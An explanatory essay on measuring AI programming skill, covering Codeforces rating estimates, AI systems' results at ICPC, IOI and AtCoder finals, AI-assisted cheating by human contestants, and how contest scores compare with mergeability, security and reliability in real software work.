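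The 14B model's ratings ranged from 938 to 2673. The lowest came from Round 1024 (Div. 1), in which it solved nothing and finished last of 857. No finite rating corresponds to last place, so 938 is probably the search's lower limit. Solving one problem can raise a model's rating far above such a limit. In Round 1021 (Div. 1), the 8B model solved nothing and got 982, while the 14B model solved one problem, came 625th of 651 and got 1568.

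The highest rating came from Round 1028 (Div. 1), where the 14B model placed 135th of 956. In the Div. 2 version of that round, it placed fifth of 18,314 but received a rating of only 2018, again apparently the ceiling.

Some of the variation comes from the models themselves. In Round 1004 (Div. 2), the 8B model solved the first, fifth and sixth problems but not the second, third or fourth. Wang, Lee and colleagues also found, as the medallists had in 2025, that models did better on problems that use standard techniques than on problems that need an unusual idea.

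The 14B model's average rating over the rounds is about 1930. The ratings have a standard deviation of around 355 points, so the standard error of the average is about 50. With eight rounds, the standard error would be about 125. The average also depends on which rounds are included. Leaving out the eleven Div. 3 and Div. 4 rounds would raise it to about 2000, even though the model did very well in them.

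### Rating a model from problem difficulties

Baggio and colleagues estimate a model's rating from which problems it solved, without using its contest rank. They treat each problem as an opponent whose rating is its official Codeforces difficulty, so a model rated 2000 has a 50% chance of solving a problem rated 2000. The estimate is the rating that best fits the model's results. Submission order and time don't affect it, and the strength of the field affects it only through the difficulty ratings.

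This method would also give an infinite rating to a model that solves everything, so the researchers add a prior, an initial assumption about which ratings are likely. The choice of prior can strongly influence the estimate. Suppose a model solves all ten problems rated 2000. A bell-shaped prior centred on 1500 gives it a rating of about 2460 if the prior's standard deviation is 500, and about 2670 if it is 1000. An evaluator who uses this method should publish the prior and show how much the rating changes under another one.

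### A protocol for comparable ratings

*Solvita* has a good procedure for turning live Codeforces results into a rating. It uses the place minus one, averages over a fixed set of rounds, and gives a standard error. But its search for a rating runs from −500 to 5000, so a first place would count as 5000, and one win plus 19 rounds at 3000 would average 3100. It also ranks contestants by problems solved, whereas regular Codeforces rounds give more points for harder problems.

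The following protocol keeps *Solvita*'s strengths and deals with the other problems above.

1. Choose the rounds before seeing any results, and use the same ones for every model. They should be newer than every model's training cutoff and include humans stronger than the models. For a strong model, that means Div. 1 or combined rounds.

2. Fix the scaffold, the computing budget and the number of submissions per problem. Submit programs in the order in which the system produces them, and stop after the first acceptance.

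3. Run the system within the contest's time limit and record when it submits each program. If a live run is impossible, state what submission times the calculation assumes.

4. Use the official judge. If only local tests are available, check them first against programs with known verdicts.

5. Rank the system by the round's own scoring rule among humans who had a rating before it began. This assumes that they earned those ratings without help from AI.

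6. Solve for the rating with the place minus one. Report a first place as a lower limit and a last place as an upper limit, and don't average the ends of the search range as if they were measurements.

7. Repeat the whole set of rounds several times. Average the runs within each round first, then calculate the standard error across rounds.

8. Publish the problems solved, place, field size and rating for every round. Wang, Lee and colleagues did this, which is why a reader can spot the ceilings in their results.

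Evaluators should also run the competing models themselves instead of copying published figures. Ficek and colleagues did this and reported pass rates and points, which are easier to reproduce than a rating because they don't depend on a particular group of human contestants.

### Ratings reported in 2026

The ratings that companies published in early 2026 are near the top of the human range.

| Model | Codeforces rating | Source |
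|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Deep Think | 3455 | Google |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro, maximum reasoning | 3206 | DeepSeek |
| GPT-5.4, extra-high reasoning | 3168 | DeepSeek |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, high reasoning | 3052 | DeepSeek |

The first figure is from Google's February announcement, *Gemini 3 Deep Think*. A Codeforces user, dhuamanilu (2026), noted that the model achieved it without tools. The other three are from DeepSeek's model card for V4-Pro, which was released as a preview on 24 April, according to SemiAnalysis. The card has no rating for Claude Opus 4.6, Kimi K2.6 or GLM-5.1. A missing rating doesn't necessarily mean a poor result. For example, Google's *gemini 3 deep think model evaluation* (2026) left out GPT-5.2's Codeforces rating because of repeated connection timeouts.

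ForkLog reports that DeepSeek equates its rating of 3206 with 23rd place among active human programmers. On a Codeforces page from around the end of April, seven people had ratings above Gemini 3 Deep Think's 3455, and the highest was 3792. Few people have ratings this high, so an estimate in this range depends on how a handful of them performed.

DeepSeek V4-Pro's 38-point lead over GPT-5.4 would give it a 55% chance of finishing ahead in a contest. Near the top of a field, finishing second rather than third in a single round can make a difference of about 120 points, three times that lead. Gemini 3 Deep Think leads DeepSeek V4-Pro by 249 points, but this lead is meaningful only if Google and DeepSeek used comparable rounds, numbers of attempts and rules for first place.

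## Comparing an AI system with human contestants

Evaluators usually estimate a rating by inserting the model into the standings of a finished contest. A live entry is a more direct comparison because the system works on the problems during the contest. OpenAI's entry at the 2024 IOI placed around the middle of the field, and later entries did much better.

| Contest | Company | AI system's result | Best human result |
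|---|---|---|---|
| AtCoder World Tour Finals 2025, heuristic | OpenAI | second place | first place |
| IOI 2025 | OpenAI | sixth place | first place |
| ICPC World Finals 2025 | OpenAI | 12 of 12 problems | 11 of 12 problems |
| ICPC World Finals 2025 | Google | 10 of 12 problems | 11 of 12 problems |
| AtCoder World Tour Finals 2026, heuristic | OpenAI | first place | second place |
| AtCoder World Tour Finals 2026, algorithm | OpenAI | 8,300 points | 4,300 points |

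NVIDIA's run at the 2026 IOI, in which Ficek and colleagues' system outscored every human, belongs on the same list.

### The ICPC World Finals in Baku

On 4 September 2025, 139 university teams in Baku, Azerbaijan, had five hours to solve 12 problems. OpenAI and Google ran their systems on the same problems. Neither company officially entered, according to TechSpot, so "gold-medal level" means that a result would have earned a gold medal if the company had entered.

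The conditions OpenAI reported were close to those the students faced. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI outperforms humans and Google at the world's top collegiate programming contest*, OpenAI's system got the problems in the same PDF format, had the same five hours and sent its programs to an official ICPC judge, who marked them in parallel with the human entries. Willison (2025) learned from an OpenAI researcher that the system could compile and run code but had no internet access.

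OpenAI used two models, GPT-5 and an experimental reasoning model. Both wrote programs, and the experimental model chose which ones to submit. GPT-5 solved 11 problems, and the first submission for each was correct. The experimental model solved the last problem on the ninth submission.

Another model picked which of GPT-5's programs to submit, so this doesn't show that GPT-5 alone would have solved 11 problems. "First submission correct" isn't pass@1 either, since OpenAI's statement doesn't give the number of programs the two models wrote before one was chosen. Having one model choose among programs from two models is a form of scaffold, even if OpenAI didn't build it for this contest. Willison quotes Mostafa Rohaninejad of OpenAI as saying there was "no bespoke test-time harness whatsoever". News reports sometimes fail to separate GPT-5's results from those of the two models together. *Google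 and OpenAI Models Outperform Humans at ICPC Coding Finals*, which names St. Petersburg State University as the best human team, credits GPT-5 with all 12 problems before mentioning the other model.

*Gemini achieves gold-medal level at the International Collegiate Programming Contest World Finals* (Lin and Cheng, 2025) describes Google's entry, an advanced version of Gemini 2.5 Deep Think that competed remotely under the organisers' guidance and started ten minutes after the humans. Several agents each proposed solutions, ran code and tests in terminals, and revised their programs based on all the attempts. The system solved eight problems within 45 minutes and two more within three hours. With a total time of 677 minutes, it would have placed second among the university teams.

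Gemini's ten correct solutions included one to Problem C, which no university team solved. In this problem, liquid flows through a network of ducts into a set of reservoirs, and each duct can be open, closed or partly open. The program has to find the duct settings that fill all the reservoirs as quickly as possible. There are infinitely many combinations, so it can't try them all.

Gemini gave each reservoir a priority value. For any fixed set of priorities, dynamic programming finds the best setting of the ducts. By the minimax theorem from game theory, the original problem can then be solved by finding the priorities under which even the best flow is most constrained. The search space is bowl-shaped, with a single lowest point. The program finds that point by ternary search, which compares two points inside a range and discards the part that can't contain the minimum.

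Gemini solved Problem C, which no human team solved, within half an hour, but it failed on two others. The best human team solved the other 11 problems, including both that Gemini missed. A system can therefore be far ahead of people on one problem and behind them on another in the same contest, and a placing of "second" doesn't show this.

Lin and Cheng also report that a similar version reached gold-medal level on the 2023 and 2024 finals, "performing as well as the world's top 20 competitive coders". This is weaker evidence because those problems were already public and the result comes from internal studies.

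The 2025 finals are still the most recent. In July, ICPC's *Schedule of Events* (2026) listed the 2026 World Finals for 15–20 November 2026, but ICPC now lists them for 4–9 April 2027. Its website for the finals doesn't mention any AI entrants.

### OpenAI at the IOI and AtCoder

At IOI 2025, five of the 330 human contestants scored higher than OpenAI's system, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's AI beats every human at AtCoder, a top competitive programming contest*. About a twelfth of IOI contestants get gold, or 27 people out of 330, so sixth place is well inside the gold range. OpenAI says it didn't train the 2025 system specifically for the contest, unlike its 2024 entry. The Decoder doesn't describe the tools or supervision, so this result is harder to assess than the ICPC one.

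AtCoder's World Tour Finals bring some of the world's best competitive programmers to Japan for two contests. The algorithm contest has problems whose answers are either right or wrong, as in the ICPC. The heuristic contest has a single problem for which finding the perfect answer is impractical, such as planning routes for a fleet of delivery vans. It ranks programs by the quality of their answers, so contestants can always try to improve their programs.

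The 2025 heuristic final lasted ten hours. OpenAI's system worked without human help and led early on, but a contestant known as Psyho overtook it and won.

The 2026 heuristic final lasted two days. According to Understanding AI's *An OpenAI model crushed top human programmers at a world coding competition* (2026), the organisers chose a problem designed to favour human contestants. OpenAI's system still won, and the choice of problem makes that win more convincing. Psyho guessed that humans would have needed at least a few more days to match its score, but stressed that this was hard to predict.

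The algorithm final followed and gave contestants seven hours for five problems. AtCoder's *World Tour Finals 2026 Algorithm* lists 900 points each for problems A and B, 1,500 for C, and 2,500 each for D and E. OpenAI's system solved all five, for 8,300 points. The runner-up, tour1st, scored 4,300. None of the 12 human finalists solved C or E, so tour1st's points must have come from A, B and D (900 + 900 + 2,500).

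As in Baku, the problems that were hard for the humans were not always hard for the system. The system solved C quickly, along with A and B. It needed about three hours and several failed attempts to solve D, although at least one human solved it. E took even longer.

Borys Minaiev, who works on reasoning models at OpenAI, said during the livestream that the system was a model comparable to GPT-5.6, with a small scaffold for using more computing power and no internet access. He said OpenAI's systems couldn't have solved most of these problems six months earlier.

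OpenAI also sponsored the event, as it had in 2025. AtCoder ran the contest and offered an extra 600,000 yen to any human who won and beat the AI, so the contestants had a strong reason to try. Nothing suggests that the sponsorship affected the marking. But readers depend on OpenAI for the details of its system, and a company can choose to enter and sponsor contests in which it expects to do well.

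A system can win a small final by luck. If it were exactly as good as 12 equally matched finalists, it would win one final in 13 and both 2026 finals about one time in 170. The large margins of both victories make luck even less likely. The small number of problems matters more at the ICPC, where a system that fails more than one in five such problems could still solve all 12.

Sakana AI's ALE-Agent won a live heuristic contest before OpenAI did. It came first in AtCoder Heuristic Contest 058, ahead of 804 human participants, using $1,300 of computing. That contest was open to a much wider field than the finals, so winning it is weaker evidence of how an agent compares with the best humans.

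### Same problems, different working conditions

In these contests, humans and AI systems worked on the same new problems under nearly the same time limits. At the ICPC, their programs also had to meet the same standard to be accepted. The largest difference was how much work each could do at once.

An ICPC team has three people but only one computer. Over five hours, it has 300 minutes at the keyboard, or 25 minutes per problem if it attempts all 12. A company can run a separate copy of its model on every problem, or hundreds of copies. Gemini produced its first eight solutions within 45 minutes. In that time, a team would have had less than six minutes at the keyboard for each problem.

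Working in parallel can greatly reduce the ICPC's total time, which is the sum of the minutes at which the judge accepts each solution. Suppose a team and an AI system each need 30 minutes per problem and both solve ten. The team works on one problem at a time, so its solutions pass at minutes 30, 60, 90 and so on up to 300, for a total of 1,650 minutes. The system works on all ten at once and finishes them at minute 30, for a total of 300. Real teams do better because their members can think about different problems while one of them types, but the comparison still favours the system.

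Comparing the number of problems solved is fairer than comparing total time, though a system that works on several problems in parallel has an advantage on both measures. In a seven-hour contest, a person who spends five hours on one problem has only two left for the others, while such a system can spend all seven on each.

For humans and machines alike, penalties affect the ranking only when contestants are otherwise tied. OpenAI's eight rejected submissions on the last ICPC problem would have added 160 minutes to its total time, but its system would still have ranked first because it solved one more problem than the best team. In AtCoder's algorithm final, each incorrect attempt adds five minutes, according to AtCoder's *World Tour Finals 2026 Algorithm (Open Contest)*, the version open to everyone. That penalty also matters only when two contestants have the same points, and the failed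 attempts at problem D did not affect the final ranking of OpenAI's system.

Gemini's late start probably gave it little advantage in solving the problems, but it makes the time total ambiguous. Lin and Cheng don't say whether the 677 minutes are counted from the start of the contest or from Gemini's start. The two totals would differ by ten minutes for each of the ten solved problems, or 100 minutes.

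Under the rules of AtCoder's two-day *World Tour Finals 2026 Heuristic*, contestants had to wait at least five minutes between submissions and couldn't submit from 22:00 to 08:00. These limits stop an AI system from flooding the judge, but don't by themselves stop it from testing ideas all night while the humans sleep. A report on such a contest should therefore state whether the system kept running overnight.

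Supervision differed more than any other condition. ICPC finalists work in a supervised room, and the July schedule banned electronic devices from the team area. Google's system ran remotely. ICPC confirmed that the system's submitted solutions were complete and accepted, but Lin and Cheng state that this review didn't extend to "our system, processes, or underlying model". Accepted solutions can't prove that the model had no internet access or that no engineer intervened, so the public has to trust Google on both points.

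Organisers could check more of the conditions under which an AI system competes without seeing the company's secrets. They could require the company to name the system version before the start, have an observer present, and log the network traffic and every human command. Whoever reports the result should state which conditions the organisers checked and which only the company has described.

### Do the resources need to be equal?

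Differences in computing power don't matter for some purposes, such as finding out whether a machine can solve a problem like the one with the ducts. That test requires a new problem, a reliable judge and assurance that no human helped. A correct solution is still correct if the machine used a thousand processors instead of one, though it is more expensive.

There is also no obvious way to make the resources equal. Limiting a system to one copy of its model would not limit how fast the hardware runs it. Matching spending would produce a different limit from matching electricity use. Organizers would also have to decide whether to count the computing used to train the model and the students' years of practice. They don't need to settle these questions if the claim is only that the system solved the problems in five hours.

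The argument doesn't justify every claim that companies make from such results. The claim that a system "would have placed second" relies on a ranking rule that uses total time, which rewards parallel work. Calling the system a better programmer than the contestants goes further, because it treats the result as a general comparison of ability. Anyone deciding whether to use the system also needs to know its price. Sakana AI published a cost for its win, and Ficek and colleagues gave the number of processors for theirs. Neither Lin and Cheng nor the OpenAI statements that Willison quotes give a figure for computing.

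An evaluator can accept any amount of computing if the report states it, but should be strict about human help and access to solutions. If an engineer chose between two candidate programs, or the problems leaked before the contest started, even the claim that the system solved the problems by itself would be false.

### How AI use by contestants distorts ratings

All these comparisons assume that the human contestants did not use AI. In an online contest, someone can paste a problem into a chatbot and submit the program it writes. This pushes honest contestants down the rankings and can make the AI system being tested look weaker than it is.

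Suppose 1,000 people enter a contest, all rated 1500, and an evaluator adds a model whose true rating is 2300. By the Elo formula, each person has a 1 in 101 chance of finishing ahead of the model, so about ten people should do so. Now suppose 50 of the 1,000 secretly use an AI as strong as the model. About 25 of them should finish ahead of it, along with about nine of the 950 honest contestants. With about 34 people ahead of it, the model gets an estimated rating of about 2080, so cheating by 5% of the contestants has lowered the estimate by about 220 points.

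The error in the model's rating shrinks if the cheaters keep competing, because their own ratings rise towards 2300 and better match how well they perform. But the site's experts then include 50 machine-assisted accounts, so a claim that a model "beats 99% of humans" is no longer a comparison with humans alone. If many contestants use AI to solve a hard problem, its official difficulty also falls, and a model gets less credit for solving it in a rating based on problem difficulties.

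### The rules against it

In September 2024, MikeMirzayanov announced limits on AI use during Codeforces rounds. Contestants could use AI to translate a problem statement, complete syntax or write routine code, such as code for reading the input. They weren't allowed to give it any part of the problem to solve, or to ask it to fix a program the judge had rejected.

Codeforces relied on an older method of enforcement, treating matching programs from two contestants as evidence of cheating unless the code had been public before the round. A user pointed out that an AI might write different code each time. The organisers conceded in reply that they "cannot enforce all the rules strictly" in online contests. The method can catch two people who submit the same AI-written program, but not someone whose AI-written program matches no one else's.

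AtCoder went further in October 2025. Its *Regarding Rule Changes in ABC, ARC and AGC Due to Technological Advancement* prohibits all generative AI in its three main series of algorithm contests, except for translating problem statements with a prompt specified in the rules. AtCoder banned AI code completion because it couldn't draw a clear line between harmless suggestions and ones that go beyond the programmer's intent. It also banned using AI to convert programs between programming languages, after several reports of models producing code that didn't follow the user's instructions. Contestants generally may not read the AI overviews in search results either. Even so, AtCoder acknowledges that competitive programming relies on "participants' integrity".

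AtCoder chose the 12 algorithm finalists for 2026 from their results in the 2025 Grand Contests, but its AI rules didn't cover that series until October. Nothing suggests that any finalist used AI to qualify. The final took place on site, so its human scores are far more trustworthy than those of an online round.

The rule change also doesn't cover AtCoder's heuristic contests. If their rules were looser, some of the 804 people who ranked below Sakana AI's agent may have used AI too. That would make the agent's win more impressive as a technical result, but less useful as a comparison with unaided humans.

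USACO instead changed the structure of its season, with the common start for certified scores, the platinum reset and the supervised US Open. It doesn't name AI as the reason, and only some of these changes would do much to prevent AI use.

A common start time makes it harder for early contestants to pass problems or solutions to people who start later in the four-day window, but it doesn't stop someone at home from asking a chatbot. Moving platinum contestants back to gold makes them earn their promotion again, but doesn't by itself show how they earned it. Supervision at the US Open addresses AI use directly, because someone can watch the contestants. USACO says it may give the supervised final more weight in future seasons.

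### Choosing a human reference

Human scores from old contests are trustworthy, but the models may have trained on the problems. New online contests avoid this risk, but some of the human contestants may have had help from AI. Supervised contests with new problems avoid both faults, but there are only a few each year and their contestants are unusually strong.

Copying from AI models probably had little effect on the human average for the original USACO benchmark. The average comes from contests up to 2023, and even GPT-4 could solve few of those problems, so copying from a model would rarely have helped. We can't assume the same for the 2026 online contests. The supervised US Open is a better source for that year, though it represents only students who did well enough to be invited.

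Even in a well-supervised contest, the human scores represent only people who were eligible to enter. The United States sends only four school students to the IOI, even if others might have earned medals, so the highest human score there is not the limit of what human programmers can do. The AtCoder finals come closer to that limit, but only 12 people competed in each division.

If no suitable contest exists, the evaluator can recruit people to solve the test problems under supervision. The report should give their ratings, pay, practice time and permitted tools, and the number of problems each person attempted. A few paid participants who have never used the judging software would be a poor substitute for contestants who have trained for years.

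Some organisers allow contestants to use AI. ISUCON, a Japanese contest in which people have eight hours to make a web service run as fast as possible, placed no restrictions on AI use in 2026. According to *ISUCON2026 問題解説と講評* (whywaita, 2026), the problem-setters used far more components than in earlier years, including five servers with different roles and delays between regions, because they expected contestants to cope. Results from such a contest can show what people achieve with AI, but an evaluator can't use them to compare an AI system with unaided humans.

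## What a contest score leaves out

Contest organisers settle many things before anyone sees a problem. That makes the marking fair, but it also spares contestants much of the work that professional programmers do.

| What the organisers provide | What goes untested |
|---|---|
| A complete problem statement | Settling unclear requirements |
| A problem they have already solved | Knowing when to stop looking for a better solution |
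| A task that fits in one short program | Working in a large codebase and keeping it maintainable |
| An automatic judge with hidden tests | Writing tests and protecting the program from attack |
| A limit of a few hours | Keeping a long project on course |

Suppose a shop owner asks a programmer for a page that shows total sales between any two dates. This is the range-sum problem again, but the owner hasn't said whether refunds count or which time zone to use for the dates. The list of numbers in the contest never changes, but correcting one sale at the start of the shop's list of 200,000 changes all the running totals after it, so prefix sums may be the wrong method. Nobody supplies tests, so the programmer has to write them. The page must also keep strangers out, and a colleague may have to change the code next year.

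### When people review code that passes its tests

METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, has twice compared automatic tests with human review. The first experiment, in its *Research Update* (2025), used 18 issues (requests to fix a fault or add a feature) from two large open-source projects. The projects' own developers had taken between 20 minutes and four hours to complete each issue, with an average of 1.3 hours.

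An agent running Claude 3.7 Sonnet worked on each issue without seeing the human author's tests for it. Its code passed all of those tests in 38% of runs, with a margin of error of 19 percentage points. METR's researchers then read the code from 15 runs, each on a different issue, and judged that none of it was ready to merge into the project's main code.

| Fault | 11 runs that failed the tests | 4 runs that passed |
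|---|---|---|
| Main function missing or wrong | 100% | 25% |
| Too few tests written | 91% | 100% |
| Documentation missing or below standard | 89% | 75% |
| Formatting or type errors | 73% | 75% |
| Other problems with code quality | 64% | 50% |

The tests did a fair job of finding code that didn't work. The other faults were about as common in passing changes as in failing ones, so a passing result gave little information about them. But the sample is small. None of the four passing changes was mergeable, and the true merge rate among passing changes could still be as high as 53%.

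A change that is unfit to merge can still save time. METR estimated that a person would need about 26 minutes to repair a change that had passed the tests, a third of the average time for doing the whole job. The estimate is rough, and it came from METR's researchers rather than the developers who would have had to do the repairs. Both projects also have unusually strict standards, because hundreds of people contribute to them.

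One of the issues could almost have been a contest problem. It asked for a function that cuts a piece out of a text by counting visible characters, so that an emoji with a skin tone counts as one. The request gave the function's name and inputs and linked to a related part of the library. The human author counted the characters with a function the library already had. The agent wrote its own helper function to list the boundaries between characters and worked out the count from that list. A contest judge would have no reason to prefer either version, but the agent's version gives the library's maintainers one more function to look after.

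In the second, larger experiment, METR (2026) recruited four maintainers, the people who decide what to merge, from three projects in SWE-bench Verified. This benchmark contains 500 real issues and counts a change as correct if it passes the project's tests. The maintainers reviewed 296 changes by five AI models, covering 95 issues; 265 of the changes had passed the tests and 31 had failed. They also reviewed 47 changes that people had written and the projects had merged. The maintainers were not told which changes came from AI.

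The maintainers would have merged only 68% of the human changes. Some of their rejections therefore reflect reviewers' differing tastes, or standards that have changed since the original merge. To adjust for this, METR divided each model's merge rate by 68%. Suppose 60% of a model's changes pass the tests and maintainers would merge 30%. The adjusted merge rate is 30/68 = 44%, so the gap between the two measures is 16 points instead of 30.

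After this adjustment, merge rates averaged 24 points below the test scores, with a standard error of 2.7 points, compared with 35 points below without it. Even after the adjustment, about half of the changes that passed the tests would not have been merged. The 68% comes from only 47 changes, so it is uncertain by about 7 points, and METR's error bars don't include this uncertainty. In the example, the model's adjusted merge rate would be 49% if the human merge rate were 61%, and 40% if it were 75%, so there would still be a gap in both cases.

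The maintainers in METR's set-up ignored missing tests, which favoured the models because this had been the most common fault among passing runs in the first experiment. But the models were at a disadvantage in getting only one attempt each, while human contributors usually revise their code after a reviewer comments. METR therefore doesn't claim that the models couldn't write mergeable code, and suggests that better instructions could remove many of the faults.

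The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025, so the measured gap may be out of date. METR also checked whether the gap was growing, and found that merge rates rose more slowly than test scores, by 9.6 points a year (standard error 5.5). When METR kept only the models that were the best available when they were released, the difference fell to 4.1 points a year (standard error 12.1), which is no evidence of a trend.

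Tests from real projects can also be too strict. OpenAI points out that developers often write tests to check one particular change, and such tests may reject a different solution that is just as good. METR found little of this. Maintainers read a failed change for each of 27 issues, and the tests had rejected valid work on only one.

### FrontierCode 2.0

A benchmark can include what maintainers look for, if someone writes it down. Cognition, the company behind the coding agent Devin, paid for this work. According to *Introducing FrontierCode*, more than 20 leading open-source developers built tasks from the projects they maintain, spending over 40 hours on each task. They defined what "mergeable" means for their own projects, and the grading combines tests with a list of criteria.

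A change gets zero if it fails any of the blocking criteria. Otherwise its score is a weighted sum of the criteria it meets. A model could therefore score 45% by doing 45% of the tasks perfectly and failing a blocking criterion on the rest, or by passing the blocking criteria on 75% of the tasks and earning 60% of the credit on each of those. The score alone doesn't show what share of the changes are ready to merge. Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1* notes that Cognition has also reported a separate pass rate. In version 1.1, each score is an average over five attempts, and a run gets zero if the agent looked up the solution online.

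Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) introduced a harder version in October, with 43% more blocking criteria and reference solutions that change 89% more lines of code on average than those in version 1.1. The new version also puts more emphasis on thoroughness, which means doing what a competent programmer would infer from the request and the existing code. For example, if the request describes a bug in one part of the code and a similar part has the same bug, the agent should fix both.

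Suppose a shop owner complains that the sales page crashes when it shows a day with no sales. If the yearly report crashes for the same reason, a thorough programmer would fix that too. Hidden tests that cover only the sales page would pass both this programmer's work and the work of one who fixed only that page.

Cognition contrasts this with a task from Terminal-Bench 4.0, a benchmark in which agents work through a computer's command line. The agent must write a faster version of NetworkX, a library for analysing networks. The instructions list what to leave out, state that the values 1 and True must count as equal, and require the new version to run at least 5,000 times as fast as the original. The task is difficult, but its instructions are as complete as those of a contest problem.

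| Model | FrontierCode 1.1 | FrontierCode 2.0 | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 54.6% | 45.5% | 9.1 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 53.3% | 42.8% | 10.5 |
| SWE-2 | 50.0% | 23.9% | 26.1 |
| Grok 4.7 | 47.6% | 28.6% | 19.0 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 47.5% | 26.3% | 21.2 |
| Muse Wonder 1.0 | 47.0% | 24.3% | 22.7 |
| Kimi K3 | 44.2% | 17.7% | 26.5 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 43.9% | 19.3% | 24.6 |

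The eight models were within 11 points of one another on the old version of FrontierCode and are 28 points apart on FrontierCode 2.0. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 49.1% in November, the highest score in the comparison published with Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). The best systems get full marks on recent olympiad problems, so those problems can no longer separate them, but FrontierCode 2.0 still can.

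Cognition also makes SWE-2, one of the models in the table, which is a reason for caution. But SWE-2 dropped from third place to sixth in the new version, so the change didn't improve its ranking. A more serious limitation is that "mergeable" depends on the maintainers' judgement. In 80% of the tasks, Cognition's reference solution differs from the one the project merged, often because a review had found rare cases that the original handled wrongly. One automated check found a security flaw in a project's own code.

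### Security

A contest program doesn't need to check that its input is valid. If the problem statement limits the input to 200,000 numbers, a C++ program can set aside space for exactly that many. On a public website, someone may send 300,000, and the same program will write over other parts of its memory, which an attacker may be able to exploit. No contest test would reveal this flaw, because every test has to stay within the limits in the problem statement.

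The security company Endor Labs tests agents for both function and security on real coding tasks. *GPT-6 Astra on Codex* (Compagna, September 2026) reported that GPT-6 Astra scored 82.1% for function and 34.1% for security when it ran in OpenAI's Codex. If both figures are shares of the same tasks, the agent wrote working but insecure code for at least 82.1 − 34.1 = 48% of them. The previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 67.6% for function and 20.1% for security. Security therefore improved by 14 points, about as much as function, but remained far behind it.

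Endor Labs sells security products, so it benefits from showing that AI-written code needs checking. But an evaluator who wants to know whether an agent's code is safe to put online still needs this kind of test, because contest scores and functional tests don't measure that.

### Succeeding once and succeeding every time

Contests reward the best attempt. OpenAI's system needed nine submissions to solve its last problem at the 2025 ICPC final, but it still got full credit. In many other jobs, the eight failed attempts would have done damage.

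In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) call the best a model can do its ceiling and the level it reaches every time its floor. They wrote 544 questions that most people find easy, in groups of four close variants. One question shows a picture of coffee mugs and asks how many of those in front aren't steaming.

The five best of 18 models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try. Given four tries, they could solve every group of question variants. When they had to get every variant in a group right on repeated tries, their average fell to 85.8%. Across all 18 models, the gap between the four-try score and this stricter score ranged from 7.6 to 80.1 percentage points.

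Small error rates add up when a task has many steps. If errors are independent, an agent that gets each step right 97% of the time completes 20 steps in a row only 54% of the time.

The exam doesn't test programming, and its results don't show how often a model fails on easy programming tasks. Kelly and colleagues kept a question only if at least one of five models had got it wrong at least once in four tries, so the set is harder for models than a random collection of easy questions. Visual perception also accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, whereas contest problems are mainly text. The method, however, works just as well for code. Instead of running 200 different problems once each, an evaluator could write four versions of each of 50 problems and require the system to solve all four.

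### Do contest scores predict other results?

A contest score could still predict abilities that the contest doesn't measure, just as a person's height predicts their weight. If the models that do best in contests also write the most mergeable code, an evaluator could use the contest instead, which is cheaper than testing for mergeable code directly.

Three models appear both on Vals AI's olympiad leaderboard from late October 2026 and in Cognition's table.

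| Model | Olympiad problems (Vals AI) | FrontierCode 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 100% | 26.3% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 100% | 42.8% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 95.06% | 45.5% |

The model with the lowest olympiad score has the highest score on FrontierCode, and the two with perfect olympiad scores are more than 16 points apart there. These results don't prove that the abilities are unrelated, because three models are too few, the scaffolds may differ, and two perfect scores can't predict which model is better at anything else.

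Over a wider range of models, the two kinds of score almost certainly rise together. GPT-4 could solve few contest problems in 2024 and would do badly on FrontierCode. Newer models have had more training of every kind, so they tend to be better at both. This correlation can help someone guess the year a model came out, but not choose between two models from the same month.

Cognition's *Introducing SWE-2* (2026) compares seven models on several coding benchmarks. The rank correlation between the model orderings on two software engineering benchmarks, FrontierCode 1.1 and DeepSWE 1.1, is 0.54, where 1 means the orderings are identical and −1 means they are opposite. It drops to 0.26 without SWE-1.7, the weakest model on both. Claude Fable 5.1 is second on FrontierCode and sixth on DeepSWE, although it is only about a point behind fourth place there. If two software engineering benchmarks rank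 strong models this differently, a programming contest is unlikely to predict their ranking on either one any better.

Even two versions of the same benchmark can rank models differently. SWE-2 scores higher than GPT-6 Astra on Terminal-Bench 2.1 (92.8% to 89.9%) but lower on Terminal-Bench 4 (27.3% to 57.9%). Both models scored close to the maximum on the older version, which left little room for the 30-point gap to show.

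For earlier models, the Holistic Agent Leaderboard offers a better comparison, because Kapoor and colleagues ran the same nine models on USACO problems and on a small version of SWE-bench Verified. But nine models are still too few to show how closely the two scores are related. If the measured correlation were 0.6, the true value could plausibly lie anywhere from −0.1 to 0.9. The scaffolds could also affect the result, because the USACO agent could consult a library of solved contest problems, while the SWE-bench agent had tools for editing code.

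A more direct way to study transfer is to train a model on one kind of task and test it on another. Ficek and colleagues more than doubled a small model's IOI score through contest training, and its results on ICPC problems and LiveCodeBench Pro also rose, which shows transfer to other contest problems. Testing the model on repository tasks before and after the training would show whether the gain extends to ordinary software work. The model might even do worse on these tasks after training if it had learned to write short programs that nobody has to read again.

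Cognition's results contain a comparison of this kind for software engineering. SWE-2 is Kimi K3 with further training on coding tasks. It beats Kimi K3 by 4 to 6 points on all four benchmarks in Cognition's September table, and by 6 points on FrontierCode 2.0, which came out after SWE-2. So the training carried over to new and harder software tasks. These results don't show whether contest training would do the same.

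### New algorithms in late 2026

The best argument that AI's skill with algorithms extends beyond contests comes from research. *The Mathocalypse* (2026), by the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, describes AI-generated algorithms that OpenAI published in October 2026 for two of the most basic tasks in computing. These are the Fourier transform, which splits a signal such as a sound into its frequencies, and the multiplication of very large whole numbers. For both tasks, the new algorithms need very slightly fewer steps than the previous best methods, which took about n log n steps for an input of size n.

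OpenAI then settled the question for the Fourier transform in November, in a standard model that counts arithmetic operations. Andreas Maier's *The FFT Is Not Optimal, OpenAI Claims* (2026) reports that about n√(log n) operations are enough and that no method can do better. For about a million numbers, log n is 20, so the count drops by a factor of √20, or about 4.5, ignoring constant factors. Those factors could still make the new method slower on a real computer.

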